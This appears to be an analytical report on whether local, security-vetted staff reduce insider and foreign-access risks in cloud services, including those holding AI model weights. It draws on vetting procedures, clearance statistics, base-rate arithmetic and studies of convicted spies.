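# Security-Vetted Local Staff in Cloud Operations: Evidence on Insider Risk, Foreign Access and Sensitive AI Systems

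## What cloud staff can reach and which risks a local staff rule targets

In cloud computing, a customer such as a bank, a ministry or an AI developer rents processing power, storage and networks from a company that runs the machines in its own data centres. The customer works over a network and never sees the hardware. According to Jarnecki (2025), the provider typically secures the infrastructure and servers, while the customer secures its application data and login credentials. Jarnecki's study, *European Cloud Adoption for National Security*, was written for the Royal United Services Institute in London with support from Amazon Web Services (AWS).

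The provider needs people to do its half of that job. A cloud operator is a person whose job gives them access to a cloud service's machines, administration software or support tools. Operators have operational access, which means they can run, repair, change or inspect the system from the provider's side, whether they are on site or on another continent.

Some governments and providers want to limit who operates cloud systems. A local staff rule requires operators to live in, work from or be citizens of a given country or bloc. It is often combined with security vetting and national oversight. Security vetting checks a person's identity, record, finances, loyalties and contacts before and during sensitive work. National oversight gives a state's own authorities the power to approve, inspect, audit and sanction the operators and their employer.

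Such rules are one part of a sovereign cloud, a cloud service built to keep data, operations and legal control within one country or bloc. Jarnecki finds no unified definition of the term across either the EU or NATO. *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) defines a sovereign cloud by its compliance with a nation's geographic and legal requirements and does not include staff in the definition. In April 2026 the European Commission still awarded a EUR 180 million contract for sovereign cloud to four providers, using a score built from 48 criteria, according to its *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026).

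### Who operates a cloud

Microsoft publishes a fairly detailed account of staff roles in Azure, its cloud service. The company is describing its own design, and other providers may divide the work differently, but the account is a usable guide to four groups of staff.

Data centre technicians work on site, where they install and replace servers and network equipment and keep the power and cooling running. Microsoft classes its data centre engineers as having no access to customer data. Their access to the environment is persistent, whereas staff in the other operating roles mostly get access for a limited time. Technicians do handle the disks that hold customer data, but Microsoft says in an article on operator access that it encrypts the disks, withholds the keys from technicians, and encrypts network traffic with some exceptions. A technician can therefore read very little, but can still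 switch equipment off, because anyone allowed to pull a broken server out of a rack can also pull out a healthy one.

Platform administrators run the software that manages a cloud provider's servers. Azure groups its machines into clusters of about a thousand, each under a program called a fabric controller, which starts, restarts and upgrades what runs there. Deployment engineers install new versions of the platform, and monitoring engineers find and fix faults in it. Microsoft puts both roles in the category with access to customer data, but the access is "just in time", which means that engineers have no standing right to see customer content. They request elevated rights for a particular job and lose them when the time runs out. Microsoft says that what they can read during such a session depends on the service and on how the customer has configured it. This group's power to change or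 halt the platform is probably a larger worry than its access to data, because a bad change can affect many customers at once.

Support engineers work on one customer's problem at a time. They start with system logs, in which Microsoft replaces personal identifiers with artificial ones, as Microsoft's *Overview of the EU Data Boundary* (2025) explains, and in most cases they need no access to the platform. When the logs are not enough, they request elevated rights, as other staff do. An approved session can expose that customer's content, and an engineer who can repair the customer's service can presumably also break it.

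On-call developers write the service's code and respond when it fails. Each Azure service team must keep an engineer available around the clock. These engineers normally have no physical access to the hardware, but they can affect the service in two ways. They can log in to a live session to fix something. They can also act through the code they write, which people tend to overlook and which runs on the provider's machines for months whether or not its author ever logs in. A rule about who may log in does not restrict what developers can do through code.

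### Model weights

Clouds hold AI models as well as databases and email. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the American research institute RAND, describes them as the parameters that encode the model's "core intelligence". Weights are stored as files, and an operator with the right permissions would reach them in much the same way as any other customer's files. While the records in a copied database go out of date, a thief who copies the weights has the model itself and can run it without the developer's restrictions.

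The staff who can reach a model's weights may be spread across more than one company. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI said it shared the weights of its unreleased models outside the company only with its technology partner, Microsoft. Vetting staff at just one of the two companies would have covered only part of the exposure.

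Weights are easier to guard than algorithmic insights, the know-how for building and training a model, because a company can keep weights on a few well-protected servers. RAND notes in a later report that algorithmic insights exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Most of the people who hold these insights presumably work for the AI developer, so a staff rule written for cloud operators would not cover them.

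### Five routes to harm

An insider is a person with authorised access who uses it to do harm, knowingly or not. Public argument about cloud staff tends to run insiders and foreign governments together. Five routes are worth keeping apart:

- A foreign state compels a person. Authorities in a country where an operator lives, holds citizenship or has family order or threaten that operator into copying data or breaking something.
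- A foreign state compels the company. The order goes to the provider or its parent, and the company carries it out as official business.
- An insider acts on his or her own motives, such as money, a grievance, a political conviction or plain curiosity.
- Somebody recruits an insider who already has the job, or plants one by getting their own candidate hired.
- An outsider gets in with an operator's stolen credentials or through a software flaw, and no operator means any harm.

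The routes overlap. Under the definition above, a compelled operator, a recruited operator and, strictly, an engineer who falls for a fake login page are all insiders. They are worth separating because the remedies differ. For example, checking a person's debts might reveal a candidate for bribery, but it will not prevent a court order from being served on head office.

The risk that a government compels the provider itself deserves particular care because it requires no disloyal employee. Malikussaid and Sutiyo write that the American CLOUD Act lets US law enforcement compel US-based technology companies to hand over data on their servers, wherever those servers are. They also write that China's laws give its government broad access to data stored in its jurisdiction. A provider's controls on its engineers may not apply in such cases. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, for example, asks for the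 customer's consent before an engineer sees the customer's data, but Microsoft states that external legal demands do not trigger it. The size of this risk is disputed. Jarnecki thinks that fears about the CLOUD Act are often overstated and that dependence on foreign providers and geopolitical exposure are bigger problems. AWS, a US company subject to the Act, supported Jarnecki's study, which is a reason to look for other evidence on that point.

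### The parts of the measure

The term "local vetted staff" covers several requirements about where staff are located, what citizenship they hold, whether they have been vetted, and who supervises them. The supervisor may be a colleague who watches the work or a national authority that inspects the employer, and these serve different purposes.

An operator's location and citizenship can easily differ. An Indian citizen who lives in Munich meets a rule that operators must work in the EU but not a rule that they must be EU citizens, while a German citizen who lives in Seattle meets only the citizenship rule. German police can reach the operator in Munich, American police can reach the one in Seattle, and either operator may have parents in a third country.

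European legislators already treat the parts as separable. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which is not yet law, with four levels of assurance for clouds that serve the public sector. The Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out the criteria. Level 1 allows a provider to outsource support to companies outside the EU, under safeguards. Level 2 requires all personnel involved in the service to be in the EU, but requires citizenship and screening only if the public body decides it needs them. Level 3 makes EU citizenship compulsory. Staff who handle classified material also need a national security clearance, which is a government's formal decision that a person may have access to protected information. Level 3 also bars foreign control of the provider, except from countries that the Commission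 approves. According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), level 4 removes that exception and requires the provider to show that nobody in a third country controls the development of its software. The software criterion is the one that bears on the developers' second channel.

The European Commission had made similar distinctions for its own purchasing in its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025). Support from within the EU counts towards "operational sovereignty", which carries 15% of the total score. Exposure to foreign law falls under a separate heading, which carries 10%. The Commission explains this low weight by pointing to safeguards elsewhere in the procurement. The origin of software and its updates falls under supply chain, which carries 20%. A provider could therefore score well on local support and badly on the other two.

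The table below shows how each part of the measure might affect each of the five routes. Every entry is a hypothesis to be tested, and "could help" means only that a plausible mechanism exists.

| Route to harm | Staff work in the country | Staff are citizens | Staff have passed vetting | A vetted colleague supervises | National authorities oversee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign state compels a person | Could help: fewer operators within that state's physical reach | Could help: fewer legal duties owed to that state | Could help: may reveal family or money ties | Could help: colleague may stop the act | Little |
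| Foreign state compels the company | Little: the order goes to head office | Little: same reason | None | Little: colleague has the same employer | Could help: may forbid or penalise compliance |
| Insider acts on own motives | None | None | Could help: may reveal debts or past misconduct | Could help | Little: some deterrence through audits |
| Insider is recruited or planted | Could help: harder for a foreign service to approach staff | Could help: narrows the pool for planting | Could help: may expose false histories and contacts | Could help | Little |
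| Outsider uses stolen credentials or a flaw | Little: can block logins from abroad | None | None | Little: colleague may notice odd commands | Could help: audits may find weak controls |

For some of these entries, the rule's effect could be the opposite of the one listed. A location rule reduces the number of people who can do a given job, so a foreign intelligence service trying to recruit one of them has fewer candidates to consider. The British government's *Summary of Cloud Security Principles* supports vetting as a general precaution, warning that accidental or malicious compromise by a provider's staff is more likely if the provider does not screen and train them. The size of that increase is hard to estimate.

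### One repair at night

Suppose a German health agency keeps patient records in a cloud database, and at two in the morning the database stops accepting new entries. The engineer on call is in Seattle, where it is five in the afternoon.

The first example is a cloud without a local staff rule, modelled on Microsoft's *Continuing data transfers that apply to all EU Data Boundary Services*. After automated tools fail to repair a fault, an engineer, who must have a background check on file, reads the pseudonymised logs. She cannot find the fault, so she requests elevated rights. Software assesses the scope of her request and how she logged in, and a manager may have to approve it.

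If the engineer has to see the agency's records to make the repair, Microsoft asks for the agency's consent only if the agency has switched on Customer Lockbox. Microsoft then emails the agency's designated approver, and the request lapses if nobody answers within four days. A request sent at two in the morning may go unanswered for some hours. With Lockbox off, the engineer needs only Microsoft's internal approval, according to guidance on secure cloud use from ASD, Australia's signals intelligence agency. Even with Lockbox on, Microsoft skips the customer's consent in emergencies such as a major outage, though one agency's broken database probably would not qualify.

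She then connects from a locked-down workstation that has restricted internet access and accepts no removable media. The records stay on disks in Europe, but some appear on a screen in Seattle, and European privacy law treats that display as a transfer of data. During the session she can probably also alter or stop the database, since repairs involve doing so. If the cause is a failing disk, a technician in the European data centre replaces it but cannot read it. If the cause is a bug, developers write a patch and deployment engineers install it.

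A local staff rule would prevent the engineer in Seattle from getting a session or seeing any records. For example, under AWS's *Design approach*, the company's plan for its European Sovereign Cloud, only qualified staff located in the EU can receive access. An engineer in Europe would therefore have to be on duty. That engineer need not be an EU citizen yet, because AWS is moving gradually from a mix of EU residents and citizens to citizens alone. If the European engineer is stuck, AWS plans to let its staff consult technical specialists elsewhere, under policies that it promises to design and monitor carefully. The specialist in Seattle might then see system metrics, which may leave the EU, and suggest a command, but the European engineer would decide whether to run it. Any patch would still come from AWS's global development teams.

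A local staff rule limits the expertise available. Microsoft argues that it cannot simply replicate some of its threat analysts' skills in other regions. Microsoft has an interest in saying so, but the consultation channel in AWS's plan suggests that AWS has met the same difficulty.

In this example, a foreign state that pressures the engineer in Seattle now gets only some metrics and a chance to give bad advice, much less than before. If the American parent company receives an order, its European staff might object, but whether their objection has any effect depends on law and corporate control. An engineer in Europe now has the power to read and stop the database, and he may have debts or a grievance. A thief now needs his password instead of the Seattle engineer's, and any flaw in the database software is present in both clouds.

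## How security vetting works and how much it can detect

A local staff rule can give access to a health agency's database to a European engineer who has debts, a grievance or a relative within reach of a foreign state. Security vetting is supposed to detect these risks before he is hired. Governments vet more thoroughly than anyone else, so their clearance procedures give a fair idea of the most that vetting can detect.

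### From sponsor to decision

Individuals cannot apply for a security clearance themselves. In the United States, a federal agency or a contractor approved for classified work has to sponsor the applicant for a post that needs one. In Britain, the department responsible for the post decides whether it needs a clearance, according to the government's guide *National security vetting* (2024). A cloud provider can therefore get clearances for its administrators only if it has a government customer whose work justifies the request.

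The British criteria also cover staff who never handle secret material but could "directly or indirectly bring about the same degree of damage" as someone with access to it. An administrator who can shut down a ministry's servers seems to fit that description.

The applicant then fills in a questionnaire. The American one, Standard Form 86 (SF-86), asks for ten years of homes and jobs, and for relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. The answers give investigators their leads. A knowingly false answer is a federal crime, so lying about an old debt is more dangerous to the applicant than the debt itself. The Performance Accountability Council, a group of senior officials, runs American vetting reform. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) describes a simpler replacement, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire. It will replace three forms that are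 more than 30 years old, but agencies collected only a little over 300 of the new questionnaires between April and June 2026.

Investigators compare the applicant's answers with records. For a British Security Check, they look at criminal records, a credit agency's file, the employer's records (including sick leave returns) and MI5's records. Private employers cannot search MI5's records, which probably offer the best chance of exposing a planted candidate. A foreign intelligence service can build a clean credit history for its agent but cannot easily find out what MI5 already knows.

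For the most sensitive posts, investigators also interview applicants and people who know them. In the United States, they do this for Top Secret clearances but rely mostly on records for Secret clearances, unless something needs explaining. Britain makes a similar distinction. Interviews can reveal heavy drinking or resentment that no database contains, but only if the applicant or a friend is willing to talk about it.

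Finally, an adjudicator weighs the file. The American criteria are published in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), which has been in force since 2017 and has 13 guidelines: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that ease it. Heavy debt, for example, counts against an applicant, but less so if it came from a medical emergency and the applicant is paying it off. The adjudicator considers the whole person, including how serious and recent the conduct was, and must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

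The foreign influence guideline addresses foreign compulsion most directly. Adjudicators consider whether a relative, partner or business interest abroad could expose the applicant to pressure, and which country is involved. An American-born operator with parents in China might fail where a colleague with parents in Canada would pass. Citizenship rules would treat the two operators the same because both are American.

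In Britain, the employing department takes the final decision on a clearance. United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV) does the checks and identifies the risks, but the department is responsible for them, according to *Senior Civil Servants*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Dan Jarvis (2026). In April 2026 the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the Foreign Office had overruled UKSV's advice against clearing Peter Mandelson as ambassador to Washington. The government then suspended every department's right to overrule UKSV, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary papers. The suspension lasts until Sir Adrian Fulford finishes the review described in *Vetting Review Terms of Reference* (2026). The case concerns a diplomat, but it is relevant to cloud customers because the body that decides on an operator's clearance may also be the one that badly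 needs the post filled.

### British and German levels, and current waiting times

Germany's equivalent, the Sicherheitsüberprüfung ("security check"), has three levels under a federal act. The applicant must consent, and the domestic intelligence service carries out the checks. Like the British criteria, the act is not limited to people with access to secrets. It also covers staff at sensitive points in vital facilities, to prevent sabotage.

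| | UK Security Check (SC) | UK Developed Vetting (DV) | German Sicherheitsüberprüfung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may request it | A sponsoring body, for a post that the responsible department says needs it; mainly for regular access to SECRET material | The same; mainly for frequent access to TOP SECRET material | The federal authority in charge of the work; for company staff, usually the economics ministry |
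| Checks | Questionnaire; employer, criminal, credit and MI5 records; an interview only if concerns remain | All the SC checks, a full review of finances, and interviews with the applicant and referees | Level 1: questionnaire and criminal, police and intelligence records. Level 2: also the spouse or partner. Level 3: also interviews with people who know the applicant |
| Time | Target: 85% of cases within 25 days | Target: 85% of cases within 95 days, before the employer's decision | No statutory deadline; the higher levels commonly take months |

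The British targets come from the National Audit Office's 2023 report, *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*, which found that UKSV had been missing them since 2021. The government later reported that UKSV was meeting all its targets after a stabilisation programme (Jarvis, 2025, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*). However, when an MP asked for the actual average times, the government declined to give them (Jarvis, 2025, *Vetting*).

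The targets also leave out the final decision. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), aims to make its own decision within 95 days of hearing from UKSV, according to ONR's *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024). An applicant there could therefore wait half a year even if UKSV and ONR both meet their targets.

American figures are more detailed. The Performance Accountability Council reports that between April and June 2026, investigations took an average of 82 days for new high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, and 57 days for moderate-risk cases, which include Secret clearances. Both figures were falling. Most cloud operators who work for the American government are employed by contractors, whose staff wait far longer for a final decision. In September 2026, ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported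 that a contractor's Top Secret clearance took 243 days: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. A Secret clearance took 197 days. In both cases, adjudication took longer than investigation.

All these numbers are somewhat uncertain. The Performance Accountability Council's main report gives 67 days for the fastest 90% of high-risk investigations, while its companion volume, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), gives 60. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has judged the government's data on clearance times too unreliable for proper oversight.

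The supplement estimates that about 80% of workers in the American system start work on a preliminary decision, before their vetting is complete, although only about half of agencies supplied data. A preliminary decision rests on a clean form, fingerprints and a few checks that tend to reveal the most. Preliminary decisions for high-risk posts took about 24 days in the spring of 2026. A provider's "vetted" operators could therefore include people whose full investigation is still running, and a customer who wants completed investigations would have to require them in the contract.

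### Checks after the clearance

A clearance is based on what a person was like at the time of the decision, and their marriage, finances and opinions can change a lot before the next review. Britain formally reviews a Security Check (SC) clearance after ten years in most cases and a Developed Vetting (DV) clearance after seven, or sooner if the responsible department sees a reason.

The United States has largely replaced such reviews with continuous vetting, in which computers check arrest records, credit files and other databases throughout a person's employment. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most American clearances, stopped offering the old reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. It had announced the change for contractors' staff in May. These staff now update their questionnaire every five years instead, according to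 *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on the job board ClearedJobs.Net's blog.

DCSA's *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025) reports that about 4.18 million people are under continuous vetting. Jamison's *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (2026) reports that contractors' staff make up about 948,000 of the current total. The Council still rates its progress on managing risk as "poor" because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

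When a check turns something up, the system alerts security staff. ClearedJobs.Net calculates that there were about 1.13 new actionable alerts for every 100 people in the last quarter of 2025, where "actionable" means that nobody had already reported the matter. At that rate, a cloud provider with 500 vetted operators would get five or six such alerts a quarter. The ClearedJobs.Net figure is the best public evidence that continuous vetting finds things that would otherwise stay hidden for years.

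There is less evidence of how serious the alerts are. Jamison reports that the Department of Homeland Security told an advisory committee it had handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter, and classed 92% as low risk, 6% as medium and 2% as high. The department employs roughly a quarter of a million people, so it must be counting something much broader than new actionable alerts. Even so, about 10,000 alerts were classed as high risk in three months, and the department has not said how many of them led to someone losing a clearance or to the discovery of a spy.

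Alerts also create work for investigators. The backlog of alerts that needed a follow-up investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. One large contractor complained that unresolved alerts were keeping its employees from moving to new posts. While an alert about a cloud operator awaits investigation, it reduces risk only if the employer restricts the operator's access.

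The method also has a limit that more staff would not remove. Databases record arrests, bankruptcies and border crossings, but an operator who has come to hate his employer or has secretly agreed to help a foreign intelligence service may leave no trace in them. His manager is more likely than a credit agency to notice something.

### What private employers can check

Most staff who operate cloud systems have no government sponsor, so their employer must vet them. The employer can confirm a candidate's identity, qualifications and previous jobs, and can phone referees. It cannot ask an intelligence service whether the candidate's associates work for a foreign government. Employment and privacy law also restrict what information it may collect, whereas statutes usually allow governments to ask more intrusive questions.

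The EU now requires cloud providers to do some vetting. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets cybersecurity duties for cloud providers, data centre operators and certain other digital businesses. Its annex requires a provider to define which roles only people with verified backgrounds may fill, and to verify those people before they start. The duty applies "to the extent feasible" and where the role makes it necessary, and the checks must be proportionate to the systems the person will access. The regulation does not give providers access to police or intelligence files. Checks that comply could range from a phone call to a former employer to a month of commissioned research.

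Criminal records are particularly difficult to check. Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows an organisation to process data on convictions only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, so a candidate's consent is not enough. The permitted checks therefore differ between member states. German employers, for example, may generally ask only about convictions relevant to the job. A provider with operators in five EU countries may have to run five different checks for the same role.

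In California, where many AI developers have their headquarters, state law makes it harder to check candidates for foreign influence. When an employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) requires the employer to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and offer the candidate a copy of the report. These protections are reasonable for ordinary jobs, but if the candidate works for a foreign intelligence service, the report would show the service what the investigators had found and how. In Senate testimony quoted in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, said that the Act can prevent companies from making foreign-influence checks at all.

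The article is less pessimistic. American companies that handle weapons technology have screened foreign employees for decades under export rules that cover "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel, continuing contact with a government's agents, and business or financial ties. An AI company could screen the few people who can move a model's weights in the same way, and use parts of SEAD-4 to judge their answers. The article also suggests that the government could do the sensitive part of the work, as a presidential memorandum of June 2026 allows, and give the company only a recommendation. That would avoid the problem of the copy of the report, but the company would be relying on a judgement whose reasons it could not see.

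A private employer can imitate the questionnaire and the interview fairly well, but it has no substitute for the intelligence records, which matter most for detecting planted and recruited insiders.

### Why rare threats are hard to find

Because spies are so rare, even a good test would find few of them without also flagging many innocent people. The standard demonstration uses the polygraph, or lie detector, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. Some American agencies use it to vet staff for their most secret work. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) worked through what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, including 10 spies.

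The Council assumed a test more accurate than the research gave it reason to expect. If the agency sets the test to catch 80% of spies, the test also wrongly flags about 16% of everyone else:

- 80% of the 10 spies is 8 people.
- 16% of the 9,990 loyal employees is about 1,598 people.
- In total, 1,606 people fail, and 8 of them are spies, which is one in 200.

The other two spies pass, along with 8,392 colleagues. The agency can make the test harder to fail, but then it misses more spies. At the harder-to-fail setting in the Council's example, only 39 loyal employees fail, but only 2 of the 10 spies do. The test is then right about more than 99.5% of the people who take it, even though it misses most of the spies it is meant to find.

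The problem is the low base rate, the share of the tested group that has the trait in question. If 1,000 of the 10,000 employees were spies, the first version of the test would flag 800 spies and 1,440 loyal employees, so more than a third of the people flagged would be spies. With only 10 spies, the agency would need a far more accurate test to match that share. For half of the people flagged to be spies, a test with the same 80% detection rate could wrongly flag at most 8 of the 9,990 loyal employees, or about 0.08%.

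The Council made up the population and assumed the accuracy to show how the arithmetic works, so none of these numbers is an error rate for security clearances. The evidence for polygraph accuracy is also weak. The 57 studies the Council used all concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, in which the liar knows exactly which act to lie about. But an employee asked "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" may honestly be unsure of the answer.

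In a clearance investigation, an investigator who doubts an applicant's account of an arrest can check the court file. The polygraph has no such follow-up test, which is one of the Council's main objections to it. The Council saw good theoretical reasons to expect that combining several methods would improve detection, but it found no serious research that had tried this.

The traits that vetting looks for are also much more common than espionage. Investigators can find serious debts, convictions and undisclosed relatives abroad quite reliably, but the base rate becomes a problem again when an adjudicator has to infer from those facts who will do harm. Suppose that 5% of staff have serious debts, and that spies are four times as likely as other staff to have them. Among the 10,000 employees, about 500 would have serious debts, including 2 of the 10 spies. Dismissing all 500 would remove 498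 loyal employees and leave 8 spies in place.

Nobody outside government can say how well real clearances perform. Calculating a miss rate would require knowing how many insiders were never caught. Some people later convicted of espionage had held clearances, so the rate is above zero, but such cases establish little else. Britain does not publish how many people fail. Jarvis (2026), in *Cabinet Office*, refused to say how many applicants for DV were turned down in 2025, saying the figures would give insight into the thresholds. The government may not have a full count either. The Cabinet Office told the ICO, Britain's information regulator, that it holds no outcome where departments do not report one back. The NAO's 2018 *Investigation into national security vetting* did not assess whether the checks worked.

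### Deterrence

Vetting may prevent harm without detecting anyone. A person with something to hide might not apply, and an employee who expects to face questions might leave sensitive files alone. So a programme with a poor detection rate could still be worth its cost.

Drawing on field reports and indirect research, the National Research Council concluded that polygraph screening probably deters some violations, prompts some admissions and discourages some bad risks from applying. It thought these effects came from people's belief in the test, whether or not the test was accurate. The same presumably holds for a long questionnaire with criminal penalties for lying.

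There is less evidence that vetting in general deters unsuitable applicants. The Performance Accountability Council writes that many otherwise qualified candidates have given up on government jobs because of the vetting process. Vetting therefore does put people off, but these are candidates the government wanted. Nobody has counted the unsuitable people who stayed away, and counting them would be difficult. Losing good candidates is a real drawback for a provider that must find all its operators in one country.

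Deterrence should work best on insiders who act for money or out of curiosity and have careers to lose. It should work less well on an operator whose family a foreign state has threatened, because he may fear that state more than dismissal. A planted agent is a harder case still, because the intelligence service that sends him can choose someone with a clean record and coach him for the interview. The National Research Council also worried that well-resourced adversaries could train people to beat the polygraph.

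The Council warned that agencies that trust the test too much may neglect other safeguards, including reinvestigations and everyday vigilance. A cloud customer could make the same mistake by accepting operators' clearances as a substitute for limits on what they can do.

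## What cases of convicted insiders show about clearance and nationality

Several research groups have collected cases of people who betrayed an employer. The groups mainly wanted to learn who does this and why. Most of the cases concern espionage, because governments prosecute spies in public, while companies rarely disclose that an administrator was dishonest. Few of the people studied ran systems similar to a cloud, so the evidence applies to cloud operators mainly by analogy.

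### The main collections of cases

The best-known collection of cases belongs to the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). The US Department of Defense founded the center in 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had sold secrets for some 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses press reports, books and court papers to describe 209 American citizens who committed espionage or closely related offences. Not all of them were convicted, because the list includes people who defected, died or received immunity before a trial, provided the evidence against them was clear. It also includes Edward Snowden, who has not been tried.

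*The Resource Exfiltration Project*, a later PERSEREC study (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), examined 83 people who took material belonging to the Department of Defense. All were arrested after November 1985 and convicted. All but one were current or former defence staff, service members or contractors. That makes them a better match for cloud operators than Herbig's wider group, which includes a Taekwondo instructor and a pizza parlour clerk.

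| | All 209 Americans, 1947–2015 | The 67 who began in 1990 or later | The 83 defence cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held a clearance when they began | 138 (66%) | 37 (55%) | 53 of 70 known (76%) |
| Naturalised citizens | 50 (24%) | 23 (34%) | 17 of 57 known (30%) |
| Offered their services | 120 of 207 known (58%) | 39 of 66 known (59%) | 47 (57%) |
| Coercion or blackmail among the motives | 11 (5%) | 2 (3%) | 5 of 79 known (6%) |

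Many of the same people appear in both PERSEREC studies, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

A 2013 insider study by Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), then the government's adviser on protective security, covered more than 120 cases from public bodies and private companies. The cases went beyond espionage to include fraud and sabotage. CPNI found that 76% of these insiders acted on their own initiative after they had joined, and that about 6% had joined in order to do harm. *Insider Misuse of IT Systems*, a separate CPNI paper, sorts most computer cases into five kinds, all of which a cloud operator could commit: helping outsiders break into a network, taking sensitive information, looking up records or corrupting processes, sabotage, and fraud.

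The European collections come from the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI). FOI's *Threat of spies is increasing in Europe* (2022) describes 62 people involved in known cases between 2010 and 2021, 42 of whom had been convicted of espionage. *Espionage by Europeans* (Jonsson, 2024) analysed the convictions and found that those convicted were mostly middle-aged men who worked outside defence and intelligence agencies, much as in the United States.

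FOI published a larger study in 2026. It covers 70 people convicted of espionage in 20 countries between 2008 and 2024, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex*. Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* reports that Russia was behind 47 of the cases. *Infiltration av säkerhetskänslig verksamhet* (Holmgren, 2026) reports that nearly half of the 70 were insiders with authorised access to classified information. The others, more than half, therefore had no clearance that better vetting could have withheld. The most common method across the whole group was photography, of anything from computer screens to military transports.

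### Why most spies with secrets to sell held clearances

Herbig classes 186 of the 209 Americans as "classic" spies, who passed or tried to pass controlled national security information to a foreign government. Of these, 134 (72%) held security clearances when they began spying. The percentage would be much the same even if vetting worked very well, so it doesn't show that vetting fails.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for posts with access to secret material, and 20 of them would spy if they got in. A very good vetting office turns away 15 of the 20. The remaining five receive clearances, spy and go to prison. A researcher who studies these five will find that all of them held clearances, even though vetting stopped three-quarters of the would-be spies.

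Now suppose that the office turns nobody away. Twenty people spy, and the researcher again finds that 100% held clearances. Only cleared people could reach the material in either case, so the percentage reflects the access rules, not the quality of the vetting. Measuring that quality would require comparing cleared staff with unvetted staff who had the same access, and governments are unlikely to give unvetted staff access to secrets.

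Herbig's figures allow a crude estimate of how often cleared people spy. Thirty-seven people with clearances began spying between 1990 and 2015, or about 1.4 a year. If roughly 4 million Americans held clearances at any one time, about one in 2.8 million became a known spy each year. At that rate, a provider with 500 cleared operators would average less than one known case every 5,000 years.

That number is a poor basis for planning because it leaves out undiscovered spies and most of what a cloud customer worries about, such as an angry administrator deleting a database. It does suggest that known espionage by cleared people is extremely rare, and that low base rate makes screening difficult.

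There could be many undiscovered cases. Marta Velazquez, a lawyer at several American government agencies, became a Cuban agent in 1983, but the public learned of it only when prosecutors unsealed her indictment in 2013. She now lives in Sweden and has never stood trial. Tom Røseth, a Norwegian intelligence scholar, told Science Norway in an interview about the FOI study that the law in many countries almost requires the authorities to catch a spy in the act. The Swedish National Audit Office also thinks that the number of undetected infiltrators in public bodies could be substantial (*Infiltration in central government*, 2026).

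Late discovery also distorts trends, because the data leave out spies who have not yet been caught. The share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37% in the earliest group to 18% in the latest, which Herbig calls "heartening". Some of that fall may be real, but a spy who started in 2008 and had not been caught by 2015 could not appear in the data, while one who started in 1960 had several decades to be caught.

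The case records also leave out most people whom vetting turned away. One exception is Glenn Shriver, an American whom Chinese intelligence officers paid to apply for jobs at the State Department and the CIA. The CIA's screening stopped him before he started work, and he pleaded guilty in 2010. Herbig's tables list him as an offender without a clearance. The share of recorded spies who held clearances therefore falls when vetting catches someone like Shriver and rises when it clears someone who is later caught spying.

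The growing share of offenders without clearances, 43% since 1990, also needs careful interpretation. Across the whole period, 62 people had no clearance when they began offending. Twenty-two of them relied on an accomplice's access or memory, and another 12 used what they remembered or had kept from their own cleared jobs. More than half of the uncleared group therefore depended on a current or former clearance, either their own or an accomplice's. Most of the others passed unclassified information.

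Individual cases are more informative about vetting than the percentages because they show what investigators had a chance to notice. Some of the people vetting missed did serious harm. Cuba had already recruited Ana Montes when she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency, where she became the leading analyst on Cuba and spied for about 17 years. Cuban officers had trained her on practice polygraphs, the kind of coaching that the National Research Council worried about.

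In a comparable Swedish case, prosecutors charged two men in November 2022 with passing secrets to Russia. One of them had worked for the armed forces and, in 2014 and 2015, for the security service, according to the Swedish Security Service's *Two individuals charged with gross espionage* (2022). Holmgren identifies them as the brothers Peyman and Payam Kia, with Payam as the go-between. A Stockholm court convicted both in January 2023 and found that they had spied for ten years, according to the Swedish Security Service's *Life imprisonment for gross espionage* (2023). An appeal court also gave Peyman a life sentence that May, the Swedish Security Service reported. The police had arrested the brothers in 2021, so the spying began around 2011, and the security service seems to have hired a man who was already working for Russia.

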